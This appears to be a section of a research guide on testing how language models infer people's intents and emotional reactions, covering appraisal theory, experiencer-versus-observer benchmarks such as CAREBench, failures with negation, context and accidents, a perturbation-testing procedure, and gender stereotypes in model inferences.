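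Outsiders usually can't check whether a test event appeared in a model's training data, because the companies behind the leading models don't publish their pretraining data. Checking would be hard even with access, since searching for exact phrases misses paraphrases and translations, while searching for loosely similar text returns many irrelevant passages, such as any that mention coffee in the morning. Models can also learn the answers indirectly, from training text written by another model that was trained on them.

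The most practical solution is to write new events after a model's release, collect new human answers to them and keep both private. This rules out memorised answers, but the events may still be familiar, since new descriptions of everyday life will resemble old ones. Researchers can address this by writing pairs of events that differ in one detail. For example, one event could be "PersonX makes coffee in the morning", and the other could add "for the first time since their partner died". A model that relies on the familiar part will predict that PersonX feels "alert" in both cases, while people will give different answers for the two events.

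## Comparing predicted reactions with what people say they felt

Nearly all the tests so far compare a model's answer with what other people suppose someone would feel. Event2Mind's annotators, for example, could only guess at PersonX's reaction because PersonX was not a real person they could ask. To test whether a model can infer what someone actually felt, researchers need real events, each with a report from the experiencer, the person who lived through it. Observers are people who only read about the event.

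Observers can agree with each other and still be wrong about what someone felt. *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions in Text with Appraisal Theories* (Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger, 2022) describes a study by the psychologist Paul Ekman in which Japanese and American observers judged emotions from facial expressions. The two groups had agreement scores of 79% and 86%, but their accuracy about what the people shown had felt was only 57% and 62%. Guessing would have given 50%.

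### One event, two appraisals

Appraisal theories, a family of psychological theories, offer one explanation for such errors. They hold that emotions come from a person's evaluation of an event, not from the event itself. The person considers, for example, whether the event is pleasant, whether it helps their goals, who caused it and what will happen next. Different patterns of answers go with different emotions. Troiano and colleagues compare "the tyrant passed away" with "my dog passed away". Both sentences report a death, but the first suggests relief and the second sadness.

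The same event can lead to different emotions. Suppose PersonX misses a flight because their taxi got stuck in traffic. If PersonX thinks the driver chose a stupid route, they will probably be angry. If they think they should have left earlier, they will probably feel guilty, especially if someone was waiting for them at their destination.

In 1985, the psychologists Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth measured how people appraise events that cause different emotions. Here are some of their values, as reprinted by Troiano and colleagues. Higher numbers mean more of the quality:

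| Emotion | Unpleasantness | Own responsibility | Uncertainty | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.85 | −0.94 | −0.29 | 0.53 |
| Guilt | 0.60 | 1.31 | −0.15 | 0.00 |
| Fear | 0.44 | −0.17 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Pride | −1.25 | 0.81 | −0.32 | −0.31 |

Anger and guilt are both unpleasant, and they differ most in whom the person holds responsible. "PersonX misses a flight" doesn't show whom PersonX blames, so a system can infer that PersonX feels bad but has to guess which bad feeling. Even the inference that PersonX feels bad is wrong if PersonX was dreading the trip.

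Psychologists disagree about whether appraisal theory describes how emotions arise, how observers make sense of other people's emotions, or both (Tak and Gratch, 2024, *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective*). If it describes only observers' interpretations, a model could follow the theory perfectly and still be better at predicting what observers will say than what the experiencer felt.

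### Writers and readers in crowd-enVENT

Troiano and colleagues built a corpus, crowd-enVENT, that includes both writers' and readers' points of view. Online workers recalled an event that had caused a particular emotion, described it, and rated it on 21 appraisals from 1 to 5. This produced 6,600 descriptions of about 20 words on average. For 1,200 of them, five readers per description tried to infer the writer's emotion and appraisals from the text.

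Tak and Gratch gave GPT-4 the same task as the readers. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. Averaged over the 21 appraisals, their results are:

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Writer and average of the five readers | 0.50 |
| Writer and GPT-4 | 0.46 |
| Average of the five readers and GPT-4 | 0.63 |
| Individual readers with each other | 0.43 |

GPT-4 was closer to the average reader than to the writer on 20 of the 21 appraisals. Its agreement with the writers was 0.80 on whether the event was pleasant, but only 0.12 on whether they had expected to be able to accept the consequences. The average reader's agreement with the writers on that appraisal was also 0.12, so the descriptions probably didn't contain the answer.

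### Why averages are easier to predict

Tak and Gratch conclude that GPT-4 has learned the viewpoint of an average observer. That may be true, but GPT-4 would look closer to the average reader than to the individual writer even if writers and readers had the same point of view, because averages are easier to predict than individuals.

Let $m$ be what people typically feel about an event, given its description, and let $d$ be how far one person departs from that for reasons the description leaves out. That person's answer is $m + d$. When we average the answers of $k$ people, their departures partly cancel out. If $V_m$ and $V_d$ are the variances of the two parts, a system that predicts $m$ perfectly has a correlation of

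$$\sqrt{\frac{V_m}{V_m + V_d/k}}$$

with the average. If the two variances are equal, this is 0.71 for one person, 0.91 for an average of five people and 0.98 for an average of 20. The same predictions look excellent next to an average and mediocre next to an individual.

This effect seems to explain most of the gap in Tak and Gratch's results. They don't report GPT-4's agreement with single readers, but we can estimate it. Since readers agree with each other at 0.43, the average of five readers' ratings has about (1 + 4 × 0.43) / 5 = 54% of the variance of a single reader's ratings. If GPT-4's ratings vary about as much as one person's, an agreement of 0.63 with the average corresponds to 0.63 × (1 + 0.54) / 2 = 0.49 with a single reader. By this estimate, GPT-4 was only slightly worse at predicting the writer's ratings, where its agreement was 0.46, than at predicting a single reader's.

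### Tests with fictional characters

Many tests of emotional understanding describe events that no real person experienced. *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) presents one such test. One of its characters, Amy, is applying to a state college and a private one. The researchers vary which college she wants, whether she thinks she can influence the decision and which one accepts her. If only the private college accepts her, she will be disappointed if she wanted the state college and happy if she wanted the private one. The test has 1,280 questions of this kind, including some that give the emotion and ask about the appraisal or the outcome. Each question received about 20 answers from a pool of 567 people.

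The answer most people chose counts as correct. On questions about goals and control, participants picked the majority's emotion 64% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62%, while guessing would give 25%. The models did better than the participants on some other questions. In scenarios about safety and surprise, for example, Claude correctly inferred the outcome from the emotion and appraisals 89% of the time, compared with 76% for people. It did worse than people at inferring whether a character felt safe (61% against 70%).

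A model can outscore people on such a test without understanding anyone in particular. A model that always gave the majority's answer on the first set of emotion questions would score 100%, but its answers would differ from about 36% of the participants' answers.

Other tests take their correct answers from experts or theory. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six models five human tests. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the original studies. Three of the tests are about managing emotions, and only two ask what someone feels. On those two, the models scored 78% and 85%, and people scored 60% and 67%. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the correct answer is that Alfonso feels relief. This is the typical reaction, but a real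 person in his position might feel something else.

Scores were much lower in *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (Yeo and Jaidka, 2025). Its stories are based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate, but each is tempted to betray the other. Given the outcome, the character's appraisals and six emotions to choose from, four models chose the one appraisal theory predicts 52% to 58% of the time. In the reverse task, the models were given an emotion and linked both anger and disappointment to being betrayed, which Yeo and Jaidka consider a failure to tell the two emotions apart.

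It may not be much of a failure, since someone whose partner has just betrayed them could easily feel both. Theory is also an unreliable standard for scoring answers. In the scenarios about safety and surprise, Gandhi and colleagues found that the emotion predicted by theory matched people's choices only 41% of the time, while people matched the majority 69% of the time. Three of Yeo and Jaidka's four models were small (7 or 8 billion parameters), and the fourth was o3-mini.

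### CAREBench

The most thorough comparison with experiencers so far is Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *CAREBench*. They asked 1,000 people in the United Kingdom and the United States to describe a recent event that had affected them emotionally. A chatbot asked each person a few questions and assembled the answers into a short account, averaging 95 tokens, which the person checked and corrected. The experiencer then completed three tasks:

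1. They answered five open questions about how much the event mattered, whether it went as expected, how it helped or hurt them, whether they felt in control, and who or what was responsible.
2. They rated 22 statements on a five-point scale, such as "I saw this situation coming."
3. They rated how positive and how negative they felt, then chose as many emotions as applied from ten positive and ten negative groups.

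For 500 of the accounts, five observers read each one and did the same tasks, trying to answer as the person who had the experience would. Six models did the same. Two were GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since surpassed. The other four were small open models, two of which had extra training on counselling or emotion data.

The experiencer's own answers are the gold answers. Lower is better for the errors, which are fractions of the scale, and higher is better for everything else:

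| Measure | Human observer | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the 22 appraisal ratings | 0.389 | 0.357 | 0.365 |
| Error in how negative the person felt | 0.324 | 0.237 | 0.251 |
| Error in how positive the person felt | 0.259 | 0.213 | 0.210 |
| Negative emotions, F1 averaged over accounts | 0.564 | 0.639 | 0.630 |
| Positive emotions, F1 averaged over accounts | 0.615 | 0.490 | 0.556 |
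| Positive emotions, F1 over all choices pooled | 0.525 | 0.535 | 0.517 |
| Open answers consistent with the experiencer's | 45% | 57% | 57% |
| Open answers chosen as closest to the experiencer's | 15.2% | 14.9% | 12.1% |

Both models were better than a typical observer at predicting appraisal ratings, the strength of feelings and negative emotions, but their predictions were not necessarily accurate. An error of 0.357 is about 1.4 points on a scale from 1 to 5, which could be the difference between "somewhat agree" and "neither agree nor disagree", or worse. The models were also compared with individual observers. An average of the five observers would probably have done better than any one of them, as the average of the readers did in crowd-enVENT.

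Sun and colleagues report that all the models have difficulty with positive emotions, but this depends on the scoring method. Claude scores far below the observers when each account is scored separately and slightly above them when all the choices are pooled. The likely reason is that 544 of the 1,000 experiencers reported no positive emotion. With separate scoring, a model that lists one anyway probably gets zero for that account, while an observer who correctly lists none gets full marks. Pooling gives no credit for correctly listing none. So Claude may be good at naming positive emotions but too ready to find them, an error similar to inferring a motive when someone trips on the stairs.

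The models also missed some positive emotions more than others. GPT-5.2 identified hope in 32% of the accounts whose writers reported it and Claude in 43%, compared with 60% for observers. Both models recognised gladness and excitement better than observers did. Among negative emotions, the models did worst on disgust.

The evidence that models fall short in appraisal reasoning is weaker than Sun and colleagues suggest. Two evaluators compared the models' and observers' open answers with the experiencer's for 100 accounts, and judged the models' answers consistent more often. Observers did better only when the evaluators had to pick the single closest answer, and their lead over Claude was three choices in a thousand. The evaluators' agreement on that choice was low (kappa = 0.10).

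Claude and the observers each got some answers right and others wrong. One person wrote about the death of a friend's 96-year-old mother and said they felt "OK". When asked how the event had helped or hurt them, they said it hadn't really done either. Claude gave much the same answer, while the observer gave the typical one, that it hurt because someone they knew had died. Another person had taken his wife to a doctor, where they both cried while going over a difficult birth. He said that things had gone pretty much as expected, but Claude, writing as him, said he was surprised to break down in tears.

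Claude's second answer is an example of a more general problem. When models predicted emotions from appraisal reasoning they had written themselves, F1 for negative emotions fell by 0.055 for Claude and 0.103 for GPT-5.2. Sun and colleagues noticed that the models tended to exaggerate emotions in this reasoning. All six models made smaller errors in their appraisal ratings when they were given the experiencer's own reasoning.

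Gandhi and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning *increased* agreement with people by about seven percentage points. The two results are compatible because Amy's story includes most of the appraisals, so a model only has to combine them. In CAREBench, the model has to infer the appraisals, and a wrong inference can lead to a wrong emotion.

CAREBench is also easier in one respect than inferring reactions from event phrases, because many of its accounts name the emotion. The chatbot asked people how the situation had left them feeling, and someone whose flight to Disneyland Paris was cancelled, for example, wrote that they felt "very, very angry and heartbroken". A model that received only "PersonX's flight is cancelled" would have to infer the emotion from the event alone.

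### The range of human reactions

Sun and colleagues tested whether models can predict how reactions vary, even if they can't predict one person's reaction. They sampled several ratings from a model and compared them with the five observers' ratings. The models were poor at identifying which appraisals the observers would disagree about. The rank correlation between the models' and observers' disagreement was at most 0.20, or 0.28 with extra information. Describing an observer's age, background and personality to the model didn't reliably help. The experiment covered only the four small open models, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 or Claude has the same weakness.

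*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), whose 2026 revision includes GPT 5.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, provides better evidence about strong models. In this study, 72 Americans and eight models were asked to imagine themselves in everyday situations and rate them on 17 appraisals. There were 270 situations covering 15 emotions. The instructions named the emotion, so the task was to describe what the situation would be like, not to infer the emotion.

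The models gave similar ratings to different situations involving the same emotion, and very different ratings to situations involving different emotions. People's ratings overlapped much more. A simple classifier trained to identify the emotion from the ratings had an F1 of 0.26 on people's ratings and 0.63 to 0.80 on the models' ratings. The newest models were among the most extreme. The models also agreed with each other more than randomly chosen groups of people did.

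Each situation had fewer than four human raters on average, so some of the overlap in people's ratings must be noise. But the difference remained after the researchers controlled for this, and also when they removed the name of the emotion from the models' instructions. Asking models to answer as people of different nationalities changed almost nothing. Giving them strong personality traits made their ratings more varied, but less like those of the human group.

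This pattern helps explain how a model can do well on average but poorly on an individual. One person may feel guilty about forgetting a birthday, and another about keeping their job when a colleague was laid off. The second person may not feel responsible for what happened. A model that assumes guilt always involves feeling responsible, as it typically does, will be right about the first person but wrong about the second, and its average score will hardly drop if cases like the second are rare.

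Gandhi and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question from each model and concluded, more optimistically, that models can represent the range of human responses. But they compared the models with a baseline that gives every answer the same probability, which is easy to beat if most people prefer one answer.

### Which answers to use as the target

The right target depends on what the system is for. Tak and Gratch contrast storytelling, where a system should match what people in general would perceive, with therapy, where it needs to match what the patient actually feels. The same reasoning extends to other uses:

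| Use | What to compare the model's answers with |
|---|---|
| Writing or interpreting fiction | the answer most observers give |
| Predicting how others will judge someone's situation | the full range of observers' answers |
| Simulating a survey or a varied population | the range of reactions that different people report to the same event |
| Supporting a particular person | that person's own report |

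Observers' answers are cheaper to collect and raise fewer privacy problems. In CAREBench, each observer's annotation cost £1.68, compared with £4.20 for an experiencer's, and any number of observers can annotate the same account. Observers' answers are also the only option for fictional characters and for event phrases with variables. For labelling large collections of text, the models' lack of variety can be an advantage because it makes the labels more consistent.

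People's reports of their own feelings are also imperfect, since people tend to remember intense events and may not remember exactly how they felt. In crowd-enVENT, participants also had to recall an event that matched an emotion chosen in advance. These reports are still the best available evidence of what people felt, so a system meant to support people should be tested against them.

Such a system should also ask the person, not just infer. If someone writes "I missed my flight", asking what happened may reveal whether they blame the taxi driver or themselves. CAREBench gives some idea of the benefit. When Claude received the experiencer's own appraisal ratings, its error in predicting how positive the person felt fell by more than a fifth, from 0.213 to about 0.166. However, those ratings covered 22 statements, and few people would want to rate that many before getting a reply.

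## Finding the cases where the inference fails

An average score doesn't show which events a model gets wrong. Two models might each get 85% of intents right, but one misreads idioms while the other treats accidents as intentional. Most of the detailed evidence about such errors comes from older models, so it is more useful for deciding what to test than for describing current systems.

### Idioms, blanks and several people

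Rashkin and colleagues tested one of their recurrent models separately on idioms, events with a blank and events that mention at least two people in Event2Mind's development set, to see which were hardest. In all three groups, recall at 10 for intents was about 10% lower than on the full set. Others' reactions were harder to predict when the event mentioned those people explicitly, and idioms were particularly difficult.

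"PersonX turns the air blue" means that PersonX swears a lot. A model that builds the meaning of an event from its separate words will have trouble with this, because neither "air" nor "blue" suggests anger, and learning one idiom rarely helps with another. Common idioms appear in context many times in the training data of current models, so these models should do much better, although direct tests on idiomatic event phrases are scarce. Phrases that can also be literal are still worth checking, such as "kicks the bucket" in an event where PersonX is mopping the floor and kicks an actual bucket.

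The only way to solve the problem of blanks is to fill them in. Newer models can't solve it because the missing detail isn't in the phrase.

The drop in recall for others' reactions is probably related to the answer "none", which raises recall on the full set but is rarely correct for an event such as "PersonX punches PersonY's lights out". Events that mention other people are therefore a better test of whether a model can infer others' reactions.

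### The wrong person

A model can make a sensible inference and attach it to the wrong person. *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3's answers to Social IQa. Aubrey is making extra money by babysitting Tracy's children for the summer, and the question is what Tracy will want to do next. GPT-3 chose "save up for a vacation", a likely wish for Aubrey, who is earning the money. The gold answer is to let Aubrey know she is appreciated.

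The researchers tested three sizes of GPT-3 on the 1,954 development questions, with up to 35 worked examples in the prompt, all about the same relation as the question. The largest model reached 55% accuracy, more than 30 points below people, and going from 10 examples to 35 added only one point. It did 5 to 15 points better on questions about the agent than on questions about others. COMET also had its lowest scores on others' reactions.

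There are two reasons to be careful with this gap. First, the questions about the agent cover six relations, including what the person needed to do beforehand, while those about others cover only three, all of them on what happens afterwards. Comparing the agent's reactions with those of others would be fairer. Second, "save up for a vacation" may be one of Social IQa's switched answers, written for a question about Aubrey. If many of the wrong answers are like this, even a model that picked answers at random would often seem to have confused the two people.

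Sap and colleagues also tested GPT-3 on ToMi, a set of false-belief stories modelled on the Sally and Anne story. GPT-3 correctly answered 90% to 100% of the questions about where an object was, but at most 60% of the questions about where a person would look for it or where they thought someone else would look. Guessing would give 50%. With four worked examples, GPT-3 seemed to name the object's latest location by default, which is right only if the person saw the move.

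They concluded that making models larger was probably not the most effective way to give them social intelligence. Yi 34B's results support this conclusion, since it is far smaller than GPT-3 but scored much higher on Social IQa.

Published scores for current models usually combine questions about the agent with questions about others, so it isn't clear whether the gap between the two has closed. Even a high overall score could hide a gap. Yi 34B made five errors on the 89 sound questions in the sample from 2024, but if a third of those questions concerned others and all five errors were among them, the gap would still be 17 points. *Social-R1* reports poor results for o3 and DeepSeek-R1 on questions about who knows what, which suggests that distinguishing between people was still difficult for some models in 2025.

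### Negation and contradiction

COMET was trained on ATOMIC, in which only 2.1% of events contain a negation. In *I'm Not Mad*, Jiang, Bosselut and colleagues (2021) found that COMET often ignored the negation and responded to the rest of the phrase. For "X opposes racism", it inferred that X intends to be a racist. For "X scarcely gets sunburned", the reactions it predicted for X included "burned", "hurt" and "sick".

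To measure the problem, the researchers collected three kinds of opposites for ATOMIC's events:

- **Events with "not"**, such as "X does not play the piano".
- **Events with another negative expression**, such as "never", "no longer" or "refuses to".
- **Contradictions without a negative word.** For "X eats a hamburger", this could be "X eats a salad".

They paid workers to write about 627,000 inferences for these events and trained a second version of COMET on them together with ATOMIC. They also trained a classifier to reject answers that don't fit the event. Five people judged each answer for 100 ordinary events and their opposites. The table gives the share of answers they accepted, averaged over all nine relations:

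| Events | COMET | Also trained on opposites | Trained on opposites and filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.2% | 53.6% | 57.6% |
| With "not" | 35.8% | 45.4% | 49.9% |
| With another negative expression | 36.9% | 46.9% | 50.6% |
| Contradictions | 46.7% | 50.7% | 53.9% |

The added training closed about half of the gap between ordinary events and events with "not", so a lack of suitable examples caused at least that much of the problem. The effect of the classifier is smaller than it looks because filtering also shortens the list. If the retrained model keeps the same number of its own most probable answers without the classifier, it scores 46.4% on events with "not", and the classifier adds the remaining 3.5 points.

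Some of the remaining gap may be unavoidable. For example, the event "X does not skate around" leaves very little to infer, and it is hard to think of ten good reasons for it.

Negating an event also doesn't reverse every inference drawn from it. Jiang and colleagues point out that someone who puts a potato in the oven probably wants to make dinner, but someone who doesn't may want to make dinner too. People rarely mention that a potato stayed out of the oven unless something else happened to it, such as going into the microwave. A program that reversed every inference would wrongly conclude that this person doesn't want to make dinner.

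These results come from a small model trained mostly on affirmative phrases. A leading model in 2026 is unlikely to call an opponent of racism a racist. Less obvious cases are worth testing, such as how someone feels after *not* getting sunburned. "Relieved" is reasonable if they had spent all day on the beach, but otherwise they may not feel anything in particular.

### Context that changes the answer

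Given the event "Ella walks around her property", COMET may infer that she wants to admire the view. But in the story this event comes from, her water bill had been high, so she is probably looking for a leak. The example is from *Paragraph-level Commonsense Transformers with Recurrent Memory*, in which Gabriel, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) built a version of COMET that reads the whole story.

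They had no annotations for events in context, so they made their own training data. They collected inferences for each sentence of a story, either from COMET or from similar events in ATOMIC. A language model scored how well each inference fitted the story, and they kept the highest-scoring ones. They trained GPT-2 to produce these inferences from the full story, using markers to indicate the sentence and the relation.

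People who read the full stories judged 63.7% of COMET's inferences at least plausible, compared with 77.4% for the best version of the new model. The difference was larger on 111 cases from personal blogs, where the researchers accepted 48% of COMET's inferences and 70% of the new model's. In one case, a radio station got new equipment after lightning ruined its router and modem, and COMET inferred that the motive was "to be a good cook".

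An automatic check for contradictions barely detected this improvement. It flagged 45% of stories for the version people liked best, compared with 46% to 49% for COMET. But the check compares an inference with one sentence at a time, so it can easily miss that admiring the view makes little sense after a high water bill.

To study how often context matters, Gao, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *ComFact*, matched lines from dialogues, short stories and film summaries with statements from the extended ATOMIC and asked people which statements were relevant. Only about a quarter of the statements that matched a line by its words were fully relevant. Retrieving a stored inference because the event looks similar is therefore a poor way to infer what someone in a story wants.

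People could recognise 61% to 78% of the relevant statements from the line alone, depending on the source. The others became relevant only with earlier or later lines. For example, it may be clear that someone writes books to tell stories only once they go on to talk about fiction rather than scientific papers. On one set of dialogues, a trained model found 73.5% of the statements relevant to the line alone, 63.4% of those that depended on earlier lines, and 56.1% of those that depended on later lines it hadn't received. When it was given the later lines, it found 65.1% of the last group.

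A single new fact can also make an inference more or less likely. Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Thinking Like a Skeptic*, call such a fact a strengthener or a weakener. If $e$ is the event, $r$ the relation, $a$ the answer and $u$ the new fact, then $u$ is a weakener when

$$p(a \mid e, r, u) < p(a \mid e, r),$$

and a strengthener when the inequality goes the other way. Suppose PersonX has a pool party, and the inferred intent is to spend time with friends. Learning that it was PersonX's birthday makes this more likely, and learning that it was a family reunion makes it less likely. The same applies to reactions. PersonX may feel loved after adopting a cat, but probably not if the cat is there to deal with mice in the barn.

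The researchers collected such facts for ATOMIC events and trained RoBERTa to sort them into strengtheners and weakeners. It was right 78.3% of the time, and people were right 78.2% of the time. RoBERTa still scored 77.7% without the event and 65.2% with only the new fact, compared with 50.5% for always choosing the more common label. So it could match people while barely using the event. Much of the information it needed was in the answer and the new fact, and some of that information was in how workers wrote strengtheners and weakeners.

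Writing a suitable fact was harder. GPT-2 XL succeeded 61.9% of the time, compared with 78.3% for people. For almost half of the ATOMIC inferences, GPT-2 XL's five best strengtheners and five best weakeners had at least one sentence in common. For BART, this happened 97% of the time. A fact can't make the same inference both more and less likely, so the models often wrote sentences that were on topic but didn't have the intended effect.

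More recently, *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) compares people's and models' moral ratings of scenarios when a few words are changed. People rated campaigning for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners as much less moral than campaigning for wrongfully convicted ones. The models rated the two campaigns about equally, although their ratings of the original scenarios had closely matched people's. Rating an action isn't the same as inferring a motive, but the error is similar to COMET's with "opposes racism" because, in both cases, most of the words are familiar and the one that matters has too little effect. Models from 2024 and early 2025 also did badly on questions in which a sudden event changed the usual outcome, although the questions themselves had faults.

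### Accidents

People who step on a stranger's foot usually do so because they didn't see it. A model that assigns a motive might output "to get past" or even "to hurt them", and this mistake also affects the reactions it predicts. After an accident, the person is likely to be embarrassed and the stranger mildly annoyed, whereas a deliberate stamp would leave the stranger angry or frightened.

Few tests, if any, directly check whether models distinguish accidents from intended acts, and the usual tests are badly suited to catching models that invent motives for accidents. Because 86% of Event2Mind's events are deliberate, a system that attributes a motive to every event is wrong about only one in seven. Social IQa leaves out cases where annotators answered "none", and many prompts contain only examples with a motive.

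A random sample of events would also be a poor test, because annotators often disagree about which events are unintended. A tester needs pairs in which the wording settles the matter, for example:

| Accident | Intended act |
|---|---|
| PersonX knocks PersonY's vase off the shelf while dusting | PersonX throws PersonY's vase at the wall |
| PersonX forgets PersonY's birthday | PersonX ignores PersonY's birthday to make a point |
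| PersonX sends PersonY's message to the wrong person | PersonX forwards PersonY's message to embarrass them |

The correct intent for the events in the left column is "none". A model that answers correctly for the right column but not the left has learned that people act for reasons, but not how to recognise when they have none. Current models very likely recognise obvious accidents if the prompt allows the answer "none". They may not do so when the prompt asks only for "the reason", as it does in many applications.

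### Small changes to familiar stories

Researchers have studied the effects of small changes to a story most thoroughly in false-belief tests. If Anne moves the marble from the basket to the box while Sally watches through the window, Sally will look in the box. A model that has only learned how the familiar story ends will still answer "the basket". GPT-3 passed several of the standard tests but failed versions with changes that seem trivial to people.

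In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) review the studies that followed and conclude that newer models, such as GPT-4o and o1-mini (both from 2024), can solve many of the standard tests but are still prone to fail when the tests are changed in simple ways.

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* tests newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude, and its results are more encouraging. The published alterations may be in these models' training data, so the researchers wrote a new story for each type of alteration. Models trained to reason before answering were consistently more robust to changes in the stories and prompts. The researchers think these models find the correct solution more reliably, and doubt that they have acquired a new kind of social reasoning. Greater reliability is most of what matters to someone who only needs correct answers,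 but it doesn't guarantee that a model that does well on one set of changes will do well on another.

These findings are about tracking beliefs, so they apply only partly to intents and reactions. A reasoning model may account for the window in Sally's story because the question obviously requires care. The question "Why did PersonX do it?" looks easy, so a model may give the typical answer without accounting for an unusual detail.

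### A procedure for testers

The following procedure needs only a model, a list of events and some people to answer the same questions.

1. **Choose events that the model gets right.** People should also largely agree on the answers. Otherwise, a wrong answer after a change could have been wrong all along, a problem that faulty test questions also cause.

2. **Change one thing at a time.** Some changes should alter the answer and others shouldn't. *DERELAB* (2026), a test of how models revise their conclusions, uses the same standard: a good reasoner changes its mind when new evidence matters and otherwise stays put. With only meaningful changes, a model that reacts to everything would look excellent. The table shows some changes to "Robin reads Casey's diary", where Robin is probably curious and Casey probably feels betrayed:

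| Change | New event | What should happen to the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Different wording | Robin looks through Casey's private journal | Nothing |
| Trivial detail | Robin reads Casey's blue diary | Nothing |
| Swapped names | Casey reads Robin's diary | Casey is now curious and Robin betrayed |
| Negation | Robin refuses to read Casey's diary | The intent becomes respecting Casey's privacy, and Casey no longer feels betrayed |
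| Accident | Robin mistakes Casey's diary for a library book and reads a line | The intent to read the diary disappears; Robin is embarrassed |
| Permission | Robin reads Casey's diary at Casey's request | The intent becomes helping or understanding Casey, who no longer feels betrayed |
| Knowledge | Robin reads Casey's diary, and Casey never finds out | Robin's intent stays the same; Casey has no reaction |

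3. **Check the changes with people.** They should answer the new questions without seeing the original event, because the expected answer isn't always as obvious as it seems to the person who wrote the change. The potato is a good example. A language model can write the changes if people check a sample. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote descriptions of personal conflicts, and two reviewers checked 100 of the results. All 100 kept the central conflict, but only 94% passed every check, which also covered unintended changes and natural wording.

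4. **Ask the original question more than once.** A model's answers can vary even if nothing has changed. If 10% of answers change in meaning when the tester repeats the same prompt, and 18% change after rewording, the wording accounts for only about 8 points. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) applies rewording to the strengtheners and weakeners described above, including those for ATOMIC events.

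5. **Look at the probabilities as well as the top answer.** A new fact may make an intent less likely without making it wrong. If the model says that PersonX held the pool party to see friends in 40 out of 50 samples, and still does so in 39 out of 50 after learning about the family reunion, it has probably ignored the new fact. A drop to 15 would be a sensible response, even if seeing friends remained the most common answer.

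6. **Score the two kinds of change separately.** A model that always repeats its original answer gets every harmless change right and every meaningful one wrong. If the test has equal numbers of each, its average is 50%, the same as for a model that always switches to the right new answer for a meaningful change but also switches for a harmless one. The two models need different remedies.

7. **Use enough events for each type of change.** With 100 events, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points. With 20 events, the margin is about 18 points, which is too wide to show whether a new version of the model has fixed the problem.

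## Checking for gender, group and cultural stereotypes

Event2Mind and ATOMIC collect typical answers, and people's prejudices affect what they consider typical. For example, many people expect women to react to an argument with sadness and men with anger. A system that presents this as a common expectation describes the stereotype, which could be useful to a novelist or a sociologist, but one that just answers "sad" for women and "angry" for men repeats it. If the system tells a particular woman that she is sad, it applies the stereotype to someone who may feel something else.

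*Angry Men, Sad Women* (Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example of a woman who described a serious argument with someone dear to her and reported that she had felt angry. Llama 2 7B predicted sadness for this event when it had to answer as a woman and anger when it had to answer as a man.

A generalisation with some truth in it can still be wrong about most members of a group. In an experiment in *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026), GPT-4o guessed whether a man or a woman had written a review. When the prompt emphasised emotion, the emotional cues carried some information, but the model attributed 62% of men's reviews to women, along with 86% of women's.

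### Gender in film scripts

Rashkin and colleagues used their Event2Mind model to describe stereotypes in films. They extracted events from the scene descriptions in 772 scripts, which featured over 21,000 characters, and generated the ten most probable intents and reactions for each event. In *Pretty Woman*, for example, the model inferred that Vivian was sad or worried when she sits on her bed, lost in thought.

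They sorted the answers with LIWC, a dictionary that assigns words to categories such as family or anger. A logistic regression then tested which categories went with a character's gender. Women appear in only 29.4% of the scenes, so the researchers controlled for the number of words describing each character. These are some of the categories that differed significantly:

| Inference | More common for female characters | More common for male characters |
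|---|---|---|
| Intent | friends, family, the body, sex, eating | death, anger, risk, power, achievement, work |
| Own reaction | positive emotion, friends, reward, sex | work, achievement, power, health |
| Others' reactions | positive emotion, friends, insight | achievement, risk, sadness, anger |

The paper doesn't report how large the differences are, and with 21,000 characters even small ones can be statistically significant. Genre could also explain part of the pattern. If war films have mostly male characters, men will have more violent motives overall even when every war film treats its men and women alike.

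The model never received the characters' names or genders, because variables such as PersonX had replaced them. If $g$ is a character's gender, the share of answer $a$ among the inferences about that gender is

$$p(a \mid g) = \sum_e p(a \mid e)\, p(e \mid g).$$

Gender appears only in $p(e \mid g)$, which is how often characters of that gender take part in event $e$ in the scripts. If women and men did the same things in the same proportions, the inferences about them would be identical. So the differences must start with what women and men do in the scripts. This makes the study more convincing than asking a model about Vivian by name.

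The size of a difference also depends on $p(a \mid e)$, which the model estimates. Suppose cooking makes up 4% of women's events and 2% of men's, and the model infers a wish to help others from half of them. Cooking then adds 2 points to women's share of helpful intents and 1 point to men's, a gap of 1 point. But if the annotators pictured a woman when they read "PersonX cooks dinner", they may have written "to help" more often than they would have for a man. If the true rate of helpful intent in cooking is a quarter, the gap should be half a point.

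Rashkin and colleagues found similar patterns when they used the human annotations directly, so a quirk of the network is unlikely to have produced them. The patterns could still reflect the annotators' assumptions, because the network learned from their annotations.

Huang, Brahman and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering Implicit Gender Bias in Narratives through Commonsense Inference*, repeated the method on short stories written by people and by GPT-2, using COMET to make the inferences. COMET's descriptions of male protagonists were closer to words about intellect, and its descriptions of female protagonists were closer to words about appearance. The gap in appearance was larger in GPT-2's stories than in the human ones. The feelings COMET inferred did not differ overall between male and female protagonists.

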